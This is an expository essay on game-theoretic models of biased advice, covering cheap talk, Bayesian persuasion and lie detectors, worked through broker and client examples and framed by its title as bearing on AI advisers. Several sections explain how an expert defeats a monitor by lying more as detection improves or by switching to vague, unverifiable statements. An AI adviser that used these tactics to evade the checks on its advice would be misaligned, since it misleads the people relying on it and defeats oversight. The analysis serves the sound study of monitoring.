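# How independent monitoring changes the advice of biased experts: what models of strategic communication show, and what they imply for AI advisers

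## Why do experts give biased advice, and what could a monitor change?

Strategic communication is a field of economics and game theory that studies advice between parties who want different things. In the basic model, an expert (the "sender") knows a fact that bears on a decision but can only give advice. The decision-maker (the "receiver") does not know the fact. The expert's bias is the gap between the decision the expert wants and the one that is best for the decision-maker. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much of the expert's knowledge gets across despite this bias. A monitor is any outside source that can reveal something about whether the advice is true, such as a fact-checker, an auditor, a rival expert or a computer program.

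A client asks a broker what share of their savings to put into a fund. The broker has studied the fund and knows the right share, but earns commission on it and so prefers a somewhat larger one. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites a broker advising an investor as a typical case of talk with no binding promise behind it. The client usually cannot check the broker's research either. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) points out that banks have research departments, but clients often have no way to verify that a recommendation matches what the research found.

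In these models, the client knows about the broker's commission, knows how large the bias is and discounts the advice accordingly. Bias therefore does harm mainly because the broker cannot convey information that the client would pay for but would not believe, rather than because the client is gullible.

### Why vague advice survives when exact advice does not

In cheap talk, an expert who has learned the facts sends a message that is not binding, cannot be proved and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In its best-known version, the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here the state is the share of savings that the client should invest. The client picks an action, also a number, and the client's loss is the square of the distance between the action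 and the state. The broker's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the state plus b, where b is the bias. With b = 0.12, a broker who knows that the right share is 40% would like the client to invest 52%.

If the client took the broker's figures at face value, the broker would say 52% when the truth was 40%. If the client expected this and subtracted 12 points, the broker would say 64%. No discount stops this, because as long as each figure leads to a different action, the broker will pick the figure that leads to the action 12 points too high. Exact advice therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own.

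Now let the broker say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some state x. A client who hears "low" knows that the state is somewhere between 0 and x and does best with the midpoint, x/2. A client who hears "high" picks (1 + x)/2. For the broker to use the two words as intended, a broker who finds the state exactly at x must be indifferent between them, which means that this broker's favourite action, x + b, lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

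x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.12, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.26, and the client invests 13% after "low" and 63% after "high". A broker who knows that the right share is 20% would like the client to invest 32%. That is 19 points from 13% and 31 points from 63%, so the broker honestly says "low". The broker would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but can only exaggerate by saying "high", which would raise the investment far above 32%.

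The same reasoning covers finer vocabularies. At every dividing line the broker must be indifferent between the messages on either side, and working this through shows that each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and the total must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

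2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.12, the left side is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so at most two intervals are possible. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. When b is 0.25 or more, the broker's advice carries no information. One way to read the lengthening intervals is that advice to invest little can be fairly precise because it goes against the broker's interest, while advice to invest a lot has to stay vague.

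A client who ignores the broker and invests 50% has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two-word vocabulary the loss is about 0.035, so even crude advice from a biased broker removes more than half of it. The broker's expected loss is always the client's plus b², because the client corrects for the bias accurately on average, so the bias doesn't change the average action. Before learning the state, the broker would therefore also prefer that the client could believe exact advice. The broker is tempted to exaggerate only after learning the state, and that temptation leaves both of them worse off on average.

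Cheap talk also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the expert's words have no connection to the facts and the decision-maker ignores them. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the expert learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that advice becomes more useful as their interests move closer together. But the second result assumes that the two sides settle on that equilibrium, which the model does not guarantee.

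The other qualification is that an expert can give biased advice without lying. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) defines a lie by its words alone, as a message whose accepted meaning is that the state belongs to some set when it does not. For an expert who knows the facts, this agrees with the simpler definition of a lie as a statement whose literal content differs from the true state. By that standard the two-word broker can be truthful, because "The right share is somewhere above 26%" is true whenever the broker says it. Sobel shows that every equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel model can be read this way, as honest but incomplete advice. (The messages can also be relabeled so that the broker lies and the client decodes the lies correctly, which leads to the same actions.) A device that flags false statements would flag nothing in the honest version, even though the bias still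 costs the client money.

### What changes when the expert can commit

The broker regrets not being believed, and one possible remedy is to commit in advance to a reporting rule. Commitment is the expert's ability to tie itself to such a rule and to be known to have done so. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an expert with full commitment. Before learning the facts, the expert chooses a rule for what to report in each case. The decision-maker knows the rule, sees the report and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

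"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report its full outcome. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

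From here on, the example uses rounder numbers, which are also the ones Min and Ederer (2025) use for their illustrations in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*. A broker earns a fee if the client buys a particular share, which is good with probability 1/3 and otherwise bad. The client gets a payoff of 1 for a right decision (buying a good share or refusing a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one. The client's acceptance threshold is therefore 1/2, meaning the client buys only if the share is good with at least that probability. Without advice, the client refuses and is right two times in three.

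The broker's best rule is to say "good" whenever the share is good and half the time when it is bad. In three typical cases, one share is good and the broker says so, one is bad and the broker says "good" anyway, and one is bad and the broker admits it. A client who hears "good" therefore faces an even chance that the share is good, which just meets the threshold for buying. (The model assumes that an indifferent decision-maker does what the expert wants. Without that assumption, the broker could lie slightly less often, so that the client strictly prefers to buy.) The client buys with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 if the broker were fully honest.

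The broker cannot do better than this. Each report can raise or lower the client's belief, but the average belief has to equal the starting probability of 1/3. The client buys only when their belief is at least 1/2, so if they bought more than two times in three, the average belief would exceed 1/3.

The broker gets the whole benefit of the advice, and the client gains nothing. Out of the three cases, the client buys the good share, buys one bad share and refuses the other, which makes two right decisions. A client who ignored the broker and never bought would also be right twice. The client does learn something from the broker, since a report of "bad" is always true. But that report only confirms what the client would have done anyway, and a report of "good" leaves buying and refusing equally likely to be right.

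This client knows exactly how often the broker lies, and so has beliefs that are accurate on average, but can still be deceived in a particular case. Sobel defines deception as causing beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have caused. When the broker calls a bad share good, the client thinks it has a 1/2 chance of being good. Had the broker called it bad, the client would have put that chance at 0.

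Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that full commitment is a strong assumption, but they give settings where they think it is a reasonable approximation. The US Supreme Court's ruling in Brady v. Maryland obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will disclose the rest willingly. Schools adopt coarse grading scales and apply them to everyone. Major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A broker would come close if the firm published a rating formula and let a computer apply it. Most brokers don't do this, but the model still gives an upper limit on what they can gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the expert a larger gain.

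### The same conflict without commitment

If the broker cannot commit to the rule and everything else stays the same, nothing stops the broker from saying "good" in the half of bad cases where the rule prescribes "bad". The broker does so because saying "bad" loses the fee. The client expects every share to be called "good", so hearing it leaves the probability that the share is good at 1/3. That is below the threshold, so the client never buys.

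A more elaborate set of messages would not help. If one message led to a purchase more often than another, the broker would use it every time, whatever the state of the share. So all the messages in use must lead to a purchase equally often. If they all sometimes led to a purchase, each would have to leave the client with a belief of at least 1/2, which is impossible because the beliefs must average 1/3. So no message ever leads to a purchase, and the broker's talk conveys nothing that the client could act on. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) reaches the same conclusion in a model with many states, where the expert always wants a higher action. If nobody inspects the expert's claims, babbling is the only equilibrium, because the two sides have no interest in common.

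Cheap talk did help in the fund example, where it removed more than half of the client's loss, because the two brokers have different kinds of bias. The share broker wants a sale in every state. The fund broker wants the client to invest somewhat more than the right share, so the investment the fund broker wants depends on the state. A fund broker who knows that the right share is 5% does not want the client to invest 63%. Because their interests overlap slightly, the client can learn something from whether the fund broker says "low" or "high".

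*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) uses a result by the economists Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid to compare commitment with cheap talk on a graph when the expert's wishes do not depend on the state. For the broker, the graph plots payoff against the client's belief that the share is good. It is a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 for beliefs of 1/2 or more. With commitment, the broker can reach the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the step. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 1/2, so at a belief of 1/3 the broker gets 2/3. Under cheap talk, the broker can reach only the lowest quasiconcave curve on or above the step, meaning one that never falls and then rises again. The step already has that shape, so at a belief of 1/3 the broker gets 0.

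All of the broker's gain from commitment thus comes from randomising in the bad state and then having to follow the result. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows more generally that, outside knife-edge cases, commitment is valuable to an expert whose wishes do not depend on the state exactly when an expert who has it gains from randomising.

Real experts probably fall between the extremes of no commitment and full commitment. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, treat commitment as a matter of degree. The expert announces a rule, then learns the state and may secretly revise the rule, but the revision takes effect only with some probability. The game is cheap talk if the revision always takes effect and persuasion if it never does. In their model, more commitment gives the decision-maker more information if the expert can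 make false claims, but less if the expert can only conceal the truth. An AI adviser, whose developer sets its behaviour before any client asks a question, could in principle have any degree of commitment.

### What a monitor is worth

A monitor's value is the decision-maker's payoff with the monitor, minus the payoff without it and the monitor's cost. This definition combines two quantities that behave very differently.

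Monitoring affects the decision-maker's payoff in two ways. The direct effect is the change in payoff when the expert behaves exactly as before. Before costs, it cannot be negative, because a decision-maker who understands what the monitor's reports mean can always disregard them. The strategic effect is the further change when the expert adapts, and it can be positive or negative. Min and Ederer use these two terms for their lie detector, and Sadakane and Tam make a similar split between the direct information value of an inspection and its deterrent effect on would-be liars.

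Sometimes the strategic effect is zero and all of the improvement is direct. In the fund example, suppose an auditor finds the right share one time in four, whatever the broker has said, and tells the client in time to act on it. The broker's advice then matters only in the other three cases, where the broker's incentives are unchanged. The two intervals therefore stay the same, and the client's expected loss falls by a quarter, from 0.035 to 0.026.

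That auditor pays no attention to what the broker said. Most monitors do, which gives the expert a reason to change what it says. Fear of exposure may make the expert more truthful, which adds to the direct effect. But monitoring can also make the expert less truthful. In the example of the share, a weak lie detector leads the committed broker to lie more, by just enough to cancel the direct effect. In other cases, the harm from the expert's response may exceed the direct gain. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes settings in which better outside information, or more experts, leaves the decision-maker worse off because the experts reveal less. Kolotilin (2011), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, likewise found that having more precise information does not always make a decision-maker better off, since a better-informed person can be easier to influence.

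How much a client could gain or lose from monitoring depends on how much the advice was worth beforehand. The client with the share already makes the right decision two times in three, so a perfect monitor could add at most 1/3. This client can lose only the monitor's price, because the unmonitored advice was worth nothing and the client can always ignore everybody. Replacing that monitor with a better one is different, since the client may by then have something to lose. The client with the fund has more at risk, because the two-word advice has cut that client's expected loss by about 0.048, and a monitor that disrupted this advice could undo some of the reduction. Apart from its price, then, monitoring can harm a client only if the expert's advice was already useful.

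Monitors come in several forms, and the expert's response depends on which one it faces. The simplest is a flag that appears with some fixed probability when the expert lies, like a fact-checking label on a social media post. The flag reveals only that the claim is false. If there are just two possible states, that is enough to infer the truth, but a client who learns that "the right share is 90%" is a lie has ruled out only one number. Another form is a check that the decision-maker has to pay for. The decision-maker will buy it only if it seems worth the price after hearing the claim, and the expert knows this. A second expert also knows about the question but may be biased too, and if the two reports differ, at least one of them is false. An auditor works for a fee under a mandate that someone else has written, so it may have interests of its own.

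## Can a better lie detector make an expert lie more?

In Min and Ederer's model, the share broker's client has a lie detector. In the December 2025 version, the broker lies more as the detector improves. Unless the detector catches a large enough fraction of lies, the extra lying cancels the whole benefit to the client.

As before, the broker commits to a known reporting rule and then says "good" or "bad". The detector flags a false statement with probability q, the detection probability, and never flags a true one. The client sees the statement and any flag, then decides whether to buy the share. If there is a flag, the client knows that the opposite of the statement is true. The broker faces no penalty for a flag beyond the possible loss of the sale.

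Min and Ederer write μ for the starting probability that the share is good and t for the client's acceptance threshold. In the running example, μ = 1/3 and t = 1/2. Their client earns 1 − t for buying a good share and t for refusing a bad one, so each right decision is worth 1/2, compared with 1 in the earlier version of the example. The client earns 1/3 on average with no information and 1/2 with full information.

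### How detection makes room for more lies

Suppose the broker always calls a good share "good", and calls a bad one "good" with probability ℓ. An unflagged "good" then has two possible sources. Either the share is good, which has probability μ, or it is bad and the detector missed the broker's lie, which has probability (1 − μ)ℓ(1 − q). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the share is good is

μ / [μ + (1 − μ)ℓ(1 − q)].

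A higher q shrinks the second term in the denominator, so an unflagged "good" becomes more credible. The broker needs this probability to be at least t, but gains nothing from pushing it higher, because the client buys either way. Rearranging the condition gives

ℓ(1 − q) ≤ μ(1 − t) / [t(1 − μ)].

The left side is the fraction of bad shares about which the broker lies undetected. The right side depends only on the client's starting belief and threshold, and equals 1/2 in the example. The client will therefore tolerate undetected lies on up to half of the bad shares, however many other lies the detector catches. The broker reaches this limit by setting ℓ = ½/(1 − q), which rises with q.

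In an example with 36 shares, 12 are good and 24 are bad. Without a detector, the broker calls all the good shares and 12 of the bad ones "good", and the client buys those 24. If the client gets a detector with q = 1/4 and the broker's advice stays the same, the detector flags three of the 12 lies and the client refuses those shares. The number of right decisions rises from 24 to 27, and the client's average payoff rises from 1/3 to 3/8, so the direct effect is 1/24.

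But an unflagged "good" is now true 12 times in 21, or 57%, which is more credibility than the broker needs. The broker can therefore tell 16 lies instead of 12, which raises ℓ from 1/2 to 2/3. The detector flags four and misses 12, the same number that got through before the client had a detector. The client again buys 24 shares, half of them bad, and again makes 24 right decisions. The strategic effect is −1/24, which exactly cancels the direct effect.

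*Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains this by noting that the listener's only threat is to ignore the speaker. A weak detector doesn't change what the client would get by ignoring the broker, so the broker doesn't have to offer the client anything more.

The broker can keep this up only until there are no bad shares left to lie about. That happens at the critical value

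Q = 1 − μ(1 − t) / [t(1 − μ)],

which is 1/2 in the example. Q is also the fraction of bad shares that the broker admits to when there is no detector, and the broker responds to better detection by turning those admissions into lies. At q = 1/2 they have run out. The broker calls every share "good", the word carries no information, and the client relies on the flags alone. This client has a machine that catches half of all lies and is no better off than a client with no machine.

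The critical value is higher for clients who are harder to persuade. It is 8/9 (about 89%) if only 10% of shares are good, and 2/11 (about 18%) if 45% are good. This is because a sceptical client forces an unmonitored broker to admit to most of the bad shares, which leaves the broker more admissions to replace with lies once a detector is introduced.

Other people who follow the same broker gain nothing from a weak detector either. Economists, following the statistician David Blackwell, call one source more informative than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it, whatever their goals. At any q up to the critical value, someone who sees both the statements and the flags knows that 12 of the 36 shares are bad and gives the other 24 an even chance of being good. These beliefs are the same at every such q, so raising q doesn't make the statements and flags together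 more informative. The statements alone become less informative as q rises, so anyone who hears the broker but misses the flags is worse informed.

### Lies about good shares

Above the critical value, the broker's sales fall as q rises. The broker does better by calling some good shares "bad" than by continuing to call every share "good".

The broker can sell a good share by calling it "bad". If the detector flags the lie, the client learns that the share is good and buys it. If the detector misses the lie, the client still buys, as long as enough of the shares the broker calls "bad" are good. The broker can therefore sell a few bad shares the same way, since calling them "bad" is true and can never trigger a flag.

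Suppose q = 3/4 and there are 45 shares, 15 good and 30 bad. Under the best rule, the broker calls seven of the good shares "good" and eight "bad", and calls 28 of the bad shares "good" and two "bad". The detector flags 21 of the 28 false claims of "good", and the client refuses those shares. It also flags six of the eight false claims of "bad", and the client buks those shares. That leaves 14 unflagged shares called "good", seven of which are good, and four unflagged shares called "bad", two of which are good. The client is indifferent about all 18 and buys them. The broker sells 24 shares in total, compared with an average of 22.5 from calling everything "good".

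The client makes 36 right decisions out of 45, for a payoff of 0.40. If the broker had kept to the old rule, the payoff would have been about 0.46. The detector's direct effect is thus a gain of 0.125, which the broker's response reduces by 0.058.

In general, the optimal rule for q up to Q is to tell the truth about good shares and to lie about bad ones with probability (1 − Q)/(1 − q). For q above Q, the broker chooses the two reporting probabilities so that an unflagged "good" and an unflagged "bad" both leave the client exactly at the threshold. This gives

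probability of calling a bad share "bad" = (1 − q)(q − Q) / [q(2 − q)],

probability of calling a good share "good" = (1 − the probability above) × (1 − q)/(1 − Q).

In the running example, the rule has these results:

| q | Bad shares lied about | Good shares lied about | Client's payoff if the broker does not adapt | Client's payoff once the broker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
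| 1/4 | 67% | 0% | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0% | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 3/4 | 93% | 53% | 0.458 | 0.400 |
| 9/10 | 96% | 81% | 0.483 | 0.455 |

The client gains nothing when accuracy, q, rises from 0 to 1/2, gains 0.067 when it rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and gains another 0.1 when it rises from 3/4 to 1. A client who has to pay for accuracy should therefore buy either a lot of it or none.

### When the expert may break the rule

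Min and Ederer next treat commitment as a matter of degree, much as Fréchette and colleagues do. The announced rule binds the broker with probability α, and otherwise the broker may say anything. The client knows α but not whether the rule binds.

The broker lies about good shares only when commitment is high. In the running example, α must be at least 0.93. With less commitment and a detector above the critical value, the broker calls every share "good". Further improvements in the detector don't change this, so the client gets their full benefit.

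The broker's ability to neutralise weak detectors is much more robust. It holds whenever α is at least (Q − q)/(1 − q), which is 1/2 when q is close to zero and 1/3 when q is 1/4. A broker whose promises hold only half the time can therefore still neutralise any detector below the critical value.

With even weaker commitment, a better detector can harm the client. Let α be 1/3 and q slightly below 1/4. Even if the announced rule is completely honest, the broker is free to lie two times in three, and the detector misses too many of these lies for an unflagged "good" to reach the client's threshold. The broker can make a sale only by calling a good share "bad" and getting it flagged. The client buys almost a quarter of the good shares and none of the bad ones, for a payoff of almost 3/8.

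At q = 1/4, the detector catches just enough lies to bring an unflagged "good" up to the threshold. The broker starts saying "good" and the client starts buying. Because the client now believes an unreliable broker, the client's payoff drops to 1/3, and it doesn't return to 3/8 until q reaches 5/8.

The drop in the client's payoff may not be realistic, because it depends on a broker who tries to trigger the detector. A real broker with a good share to sell would more likely offer proof or invite an audit. The mechanism seems more general than the example, though, since any check that makes an expert more credible also makes the expert's remaining lies more effective.

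For a given detector, more commitment never harms the broker and never helps the client. When the broker has no commitment, the game is cheap talk, and detection can discourage lying rather than encourage it.

### What the detector can and cannot check

So far the broker has had to say either "good" or "bad". Min and Ederer show that if the broker may also say "it could be either", lie detection is worthless at any accuracy, even at q = 1. The broker says "it could be either" about all the good shares and half of the bad ones, and says "bad" about the rest. Every statement is true, so the detector never flags one. The client knows the broker's rule, so when the broker says "it could be either", the client concludes that the share is equally likely to be good or bad, and buys.

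Politicians seem to do something similar. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica to choose at random which incorrect statements it would check. They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021, and ten of them received a published fact-check. Those ten then reduced their incorrect statements by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Instead of making more correct statements, they spoke less, and a larger share of what they said was impossible to verify.

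In the model, the broker prefers to say nothing if the client would buy without any advice. Only a broker who has to speak, as a prosecutor does in court, reveals information when the detector is strong.

With a third state, the detector becomes useless for a stranger reason. Suppose there are nine shares costing $80 each, of which three will turn out to be worth $100, three $50 and three nothing. Without a detector, the broker does best to recommend the three $100 shares and two of the $50 ones, because their average value is exactly $80. With a detector, the broker can describe these five as "worth nothing" and the other four as "worth $100". Every statement is now false. But if the detector flags "worth nothing", the client learns only that the share is worth something, which they already knew from the code, so q makes no difference. Min and Ederer prove that this holds for three or more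 states if the client has just two actions to choose from. The proof is sound, but it assumes a client who buys on hearing "worth nothing". The vague answer looks like the greater danger in practice, because it requires no code.

The result is weaker when the client has more options, such as choosing how much to buy. The broker still fully offsets a weak detector if the client is initially inclined to buy nothing or the maximum. For some beliefs in between, even a small chance of detection leaves the broker worse off.

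The main result still holds when the detector sometimes flags true statements. If these false alarms are rare enough, the client's payoff with a weak detector stays at 1/3. The broker bears the loss, because the broker can no longer sell a good share that the detector wrongly flags. At q = 1/4, a 5% rate of false alarms reduces the broker's chance of a sale from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* (Yang, Yao and Zhou, 2025) finds, in a related model with a noisy detector, that the rate of lying first rises and then falls as detection improves.

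Whether the monitor examines the statement or the share matters much more. An auditor who discovers the truth about the share one time in four, whatever the broker has said, leaves the broker's incentives unchanged, as in the fund example. The client therefore keeps the whole direct effect and gets 3/8, while a lie detector that works equally often leaves the client at 1/3. Checking a claim probably takes less work than investigating the question from scratch, which may be why flags are so common, but in this model it doesn't help the client.

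### Punishment, shame and imperfect listeners

Marginal Revolution objects that voters in the model cannot punish a politician for lying, and that honest politicians have no costly way to set themselves apart. Adding a fine for each flag shows how much the first point matters. At q = 1/4, an extra lie about a bad share earns the fee three times in four and brings the fine one time in four, so lying is profitable as long as the fine is less than three times the fee. A fine below that level doesn't reduce lying at all, because the client's threshold, not the profit on each lie, limits the broker. A larger fine makes the broker completely honest and raises the client's payoff from 1/3 to 1/2. A better detector reduces the fine required, and at q = 1/2 any fine above the fee is enough. A detector that is worthless by itself can therefore be very valuable when combined with a penalty.

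Being caught lying does seem to hurt real speakers. Mattozzi and colleagues think the likeliest explanation for their results is that each further exposure hurts a politician more than the last, whether with voters, in career prospects or in self-image. Min and Ederer point to the opposite pattern in Donald Trump's first term as US president, when his rate of false claims rose as fact-checking intensified. Their model can explain this, but so can many other things, and a single politician's record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The Italian study is better evidence because it compares politicians randomly selected for fact-checking with others who were not. However, it measures the effect of having just received a fact-check, not that of a general rise in q.

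Shame would work differently from a fine, because a broker who dislikes lying feels bad about every lie, flagged or not. If the broker would give up 60% of the fee to avoid that discomfort, they lie more often as q rises to 0.4, as in the model. Above 0.4, a lie sells the share less than 60% of the time, so the broker stops lying.

It is unclear how strong this dislike is. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had students choose between recording a true video about a news event and a made-up one. When students were paid only if a viewer believed the video, and twice as much for a false one, 67% told the truth. When they were paid the same amounts without having to convince anyone, only 19% did. A dislike of lying can't explain that difference. In a companion experiment, students expected viewers to believe 67% of true videos and 51% of false ones, but viewers believed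 56% and 52%. Many people may be honest because they overestimate how convincing the truth is, a mistake that an experienced broker could unlearn. A similar mistake may also explain why senders did not lie more as q rose in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler's laboratory test of Min and Ederer's prediction.

The model also depends on the client drawing the right conclusion from the absence of a flag. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's rating by about 0.03, and headlines without a tag gained about 0.01. Bayes' rule also predicts a gain for untagged headlines, but a much larger one. A reader who knew the proportions would have raised the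 probability that an untagged headline was true from 1/2 to 2/3.

In a second study, the researchers explained the checking and used a large red "FALSE" stamp. The share of unstamped false headlines that people would consider passing on rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. This effect disappeared when they also stamped "TRUE" on headlines that had passed a check. The same remedy should work on the broker. If the monitor checks equally often whatever the broker says, and reports every result, pass or fail, it reveals the state with a fixed probability. It then acts as an auditor of the share and gives the broker no reason to lie more.

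Clients who read too little into a missing flag are partly protected, because the broker has less new credibility to exploit. Reading too much into it is worse. Suppose a client believes that the detector catches half of all lies when it catches only a quarter. The broker can then call all 36 shares "good". The detector flags six of the 24 lies, and the client buys the other 30 shares, 18 of which are bad. The client's payoff is 1/4, less than the 1/3 from having no detector and no broker. This error is plausible. Pennycook and colleagues showed people some headlines with tags and some without, and when they asked some of these people about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought that someone had checked and verified them.

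The last assumption is that both sides know q. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) studies an expert who knows only a range for the probability of a fact-check and judges each reporting rule by its worst case. If the expert likes full disclosure least, the worst case is always the highest probability in the range, and the expert ranks the rules as if there were no fact-checking. But the paper's fact-checker, like the auditor, reveals the truth with the same probability whatever the expert says, so it would give the expert no reason to lie more even if the expert knew that probability.

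When a detector flags only lies, a broker who is unsure how much the client trusts it has a good reason to lie less. At q = 1/4, telling 16 lies is optimal if the client trusts the detector. But a client with no faith in it ignores the flags and buys nothing, because only 12 of the 28 recommended shares are good. If the broker tells 12 lies instead, this client buys all 24 recommended shares, and a client who trusts the detector buys only three fewer than with 16 lies.

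## When does the risk of being caught make advice honest?

An expert who cannot commit to a reporting rule decides in each case whether the expected gain from lying is greater than that from telling the truth. Whether a detector makes this expert honest depends on what the expert loses when caught lying.

### How a client can punish a lie without a fine

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, adds a lie detector to cheap talk between parties whose interests partly agree. The model fits the fund broker, who wants the client to invest 12 points more than the right share (b = 0.12) and now has to name an exact figure. If the figure is false, the client sees a flag with probability q.

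Suppose the client believes every unflagged figure, and the broker finds that the right share is 40%. If the broker tells the truth, the client invests 12 points less than the broker would like, and the broker's loss is 0.12², or 0.0144. If the broker says "52%" and the claim isn't flagged, the loss is zero. But if the claim is flagged and the client responds by investing nothing, the investment is 52 points below what the broker wants, and the loss is 0.52², or about 0.27. Even if the detector flags only one lie in ten, the broker's average loss from this lie is 0.027, nearly twice the loss from telling the truth.

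But investing nothing does not punish every lie. A broker who finds that the right share is zero would like the client to invest 12%. If this broker says "12%" and the detector catches the lie, the client invests nothing, just as if the broker had told the truth. In Balbuzanov's model, the client therefore invests everything after a flag on a claim below 50%, and nothing after a flag on a claim of 50% or more, so a flag always moves the investment at least 50 points away from the claim.

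If a broker claims m and the client would respond to a flag with y, the broker most tempted by this lie is the one whose favourite investment is the average outcome, qy + (1 − q)m. That broker's expected loss from lying is q(1 − q)(y − m)², while honesty costs b². Since y and m are at least 1/2 apart, no broker gains by lying as long as

q(1 − q)/4 ≥ b².

With b = 0.12, this holds for any q from 6% to 94%. Moving the client's dividing line from 50% down to 2b, or 24%, raises the upper limit to 97%. A larger bias narrows the range, to between 20% and 87% at b = 0.2 and to the single value of 50% at b = 0.25. If b is above 0.25, full honesty is impossible with any imperfect detector.

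The range has an upper limit because a broker may want to be caught. If q is 99%, a broker who finds that the right share is 88%, and so would like the client to invest everything, can say "20%" and rely on the flag. (Full disclosure becomes possible again when the detector is perfect.)

Within the range, the client's expected loss can fall from 0.035, its value with the two-word vocabulary, to zero. All of this gain comes from the broker changing its advice in response to the risk of being caught, since the broker never lies and the detector therefore never flags anything.

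The weak point is the client's beliefs after a flag. Investing nothing after a flag on "60%" makes sense only if the client is certain that the right share is zero, and investing everything after a flag on "20%" makes sense only if the client is certain that it is 100%. Bayes' rule permits both beliefs because it does not restrict beliefs after an event that should never happen. The belief after "60%" is an extreme version of a reasonable suspicion, since this broker has a motive to exaggerate. The belief after "20%" is hard to accept, because it means that a broker who wants more investment understated the right share by 80 points. If the client instead invested nothing after every flag, only brokers who found a right share near the bottom of the scale would be tempted to lie. At q = 1/4, these are brokers who find a share below 12%.

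Honesty is also only one possible outcome. Balbuzanov shows that the old equilibria survive at any q below 1. The broker can use "0%" as a code for "low" and some other figure as a code for "high". Almost every statement is then false, so the client learns nothing new from a flag. Before the broker learns the state, both sides prefer the honest equilibrium, which is some reason to expect it but doesn't guarantee it.

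Vague language helps here, although it made lie detection worthless against a committed broker. Suppose the broker may give a range, such as "between 40% and 90%", and the client always acts on the lowest figure. The broker can then increase the investment only by stating a lowest figure above the truth, which is a lie. When the broker can give ranges, full honesty is possible at every q above the lower limit of 6%, so better detection no longer does harm.

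### An expert who always wants more

Now suppose the fund broker earns commission on every dollar and so wants the client to invest as much as possible, whatever the right share is. Without a detector, this broker's advice is worthless. *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (Dziuda and Salas, 2018) studies such an expert. Sadakane and Tam describe that paper's equilibrium as having two cutoffs, here called c and a higher one, d. The broker tells the truth if the right share is above c and falsely claims a share above d if it is below c. Claims between c and d are therefore always true, and the client follows them exactly. An unflagged claim above d may come from a liar, so the client invests only d.

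If every right share from 0 to 100% is equally likely and the client's loss is again squared, two conditions determine the cutoffs. A broker who finds a right share of exactly c must be indifferent between the truth, which leads to an investment of c, and a lie, which leads to d if it gets through and to c/2 if it doesn't. The average investment must also equal the average right share, which is 50%. Together these give

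c = 2(1 − q)/(4 − 3q) and d = 1 − c.

| q | Broker lies if the right share is below | Client takes claims literally between | Client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0.083 |
| 1/4 | 46% | 46% and 54% | 0.074 |
| 1/2 | 40% | 40% and 60% | 0.059 |
| 3/4 | 29% | 29% and 71% | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% and 100% | 0 |

At q = 1/2, a broker who finds a right share of 45% gets 45% by telling the truth. A lie such as "90%" would get 60% half the time. The other half, the client would see a flag, conclude that the right share was below 40% and invest 20%. The lie therefore averages 40%, so the broker does better by telling the truth. A broker who finds 30% prefers the lie. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, describes the same effect in a related model, where an expert with middling news who is caught lying looks just like the experts with the worst news. The middling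 expert therefore has something to lose by lying, even though the model includes no fine or shame.

Each improvement in the detector reduces both the lying and the client's loss. The committed broker lies more as detection improves, and that broker's client gains nothing until the detector passes the critical value. The lack of commitment explains part of the difference. A committed broker can lie more because only the client's average trust limits the broker's reporting rule, while an uncommitted broker lies only when lying earns more than telling the truth in the case at hand. But telling the truth must also earn the broker something. In Min and Ederer's model, a share broker without commitment keeps calling every share "good" even when the detector is strong, because admitting that a share is bad earns nothing. Removing commitment stops the broker from lying more as detection improves,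 but better detection reduces lying only if there are experts with middling news whom the client will believe.

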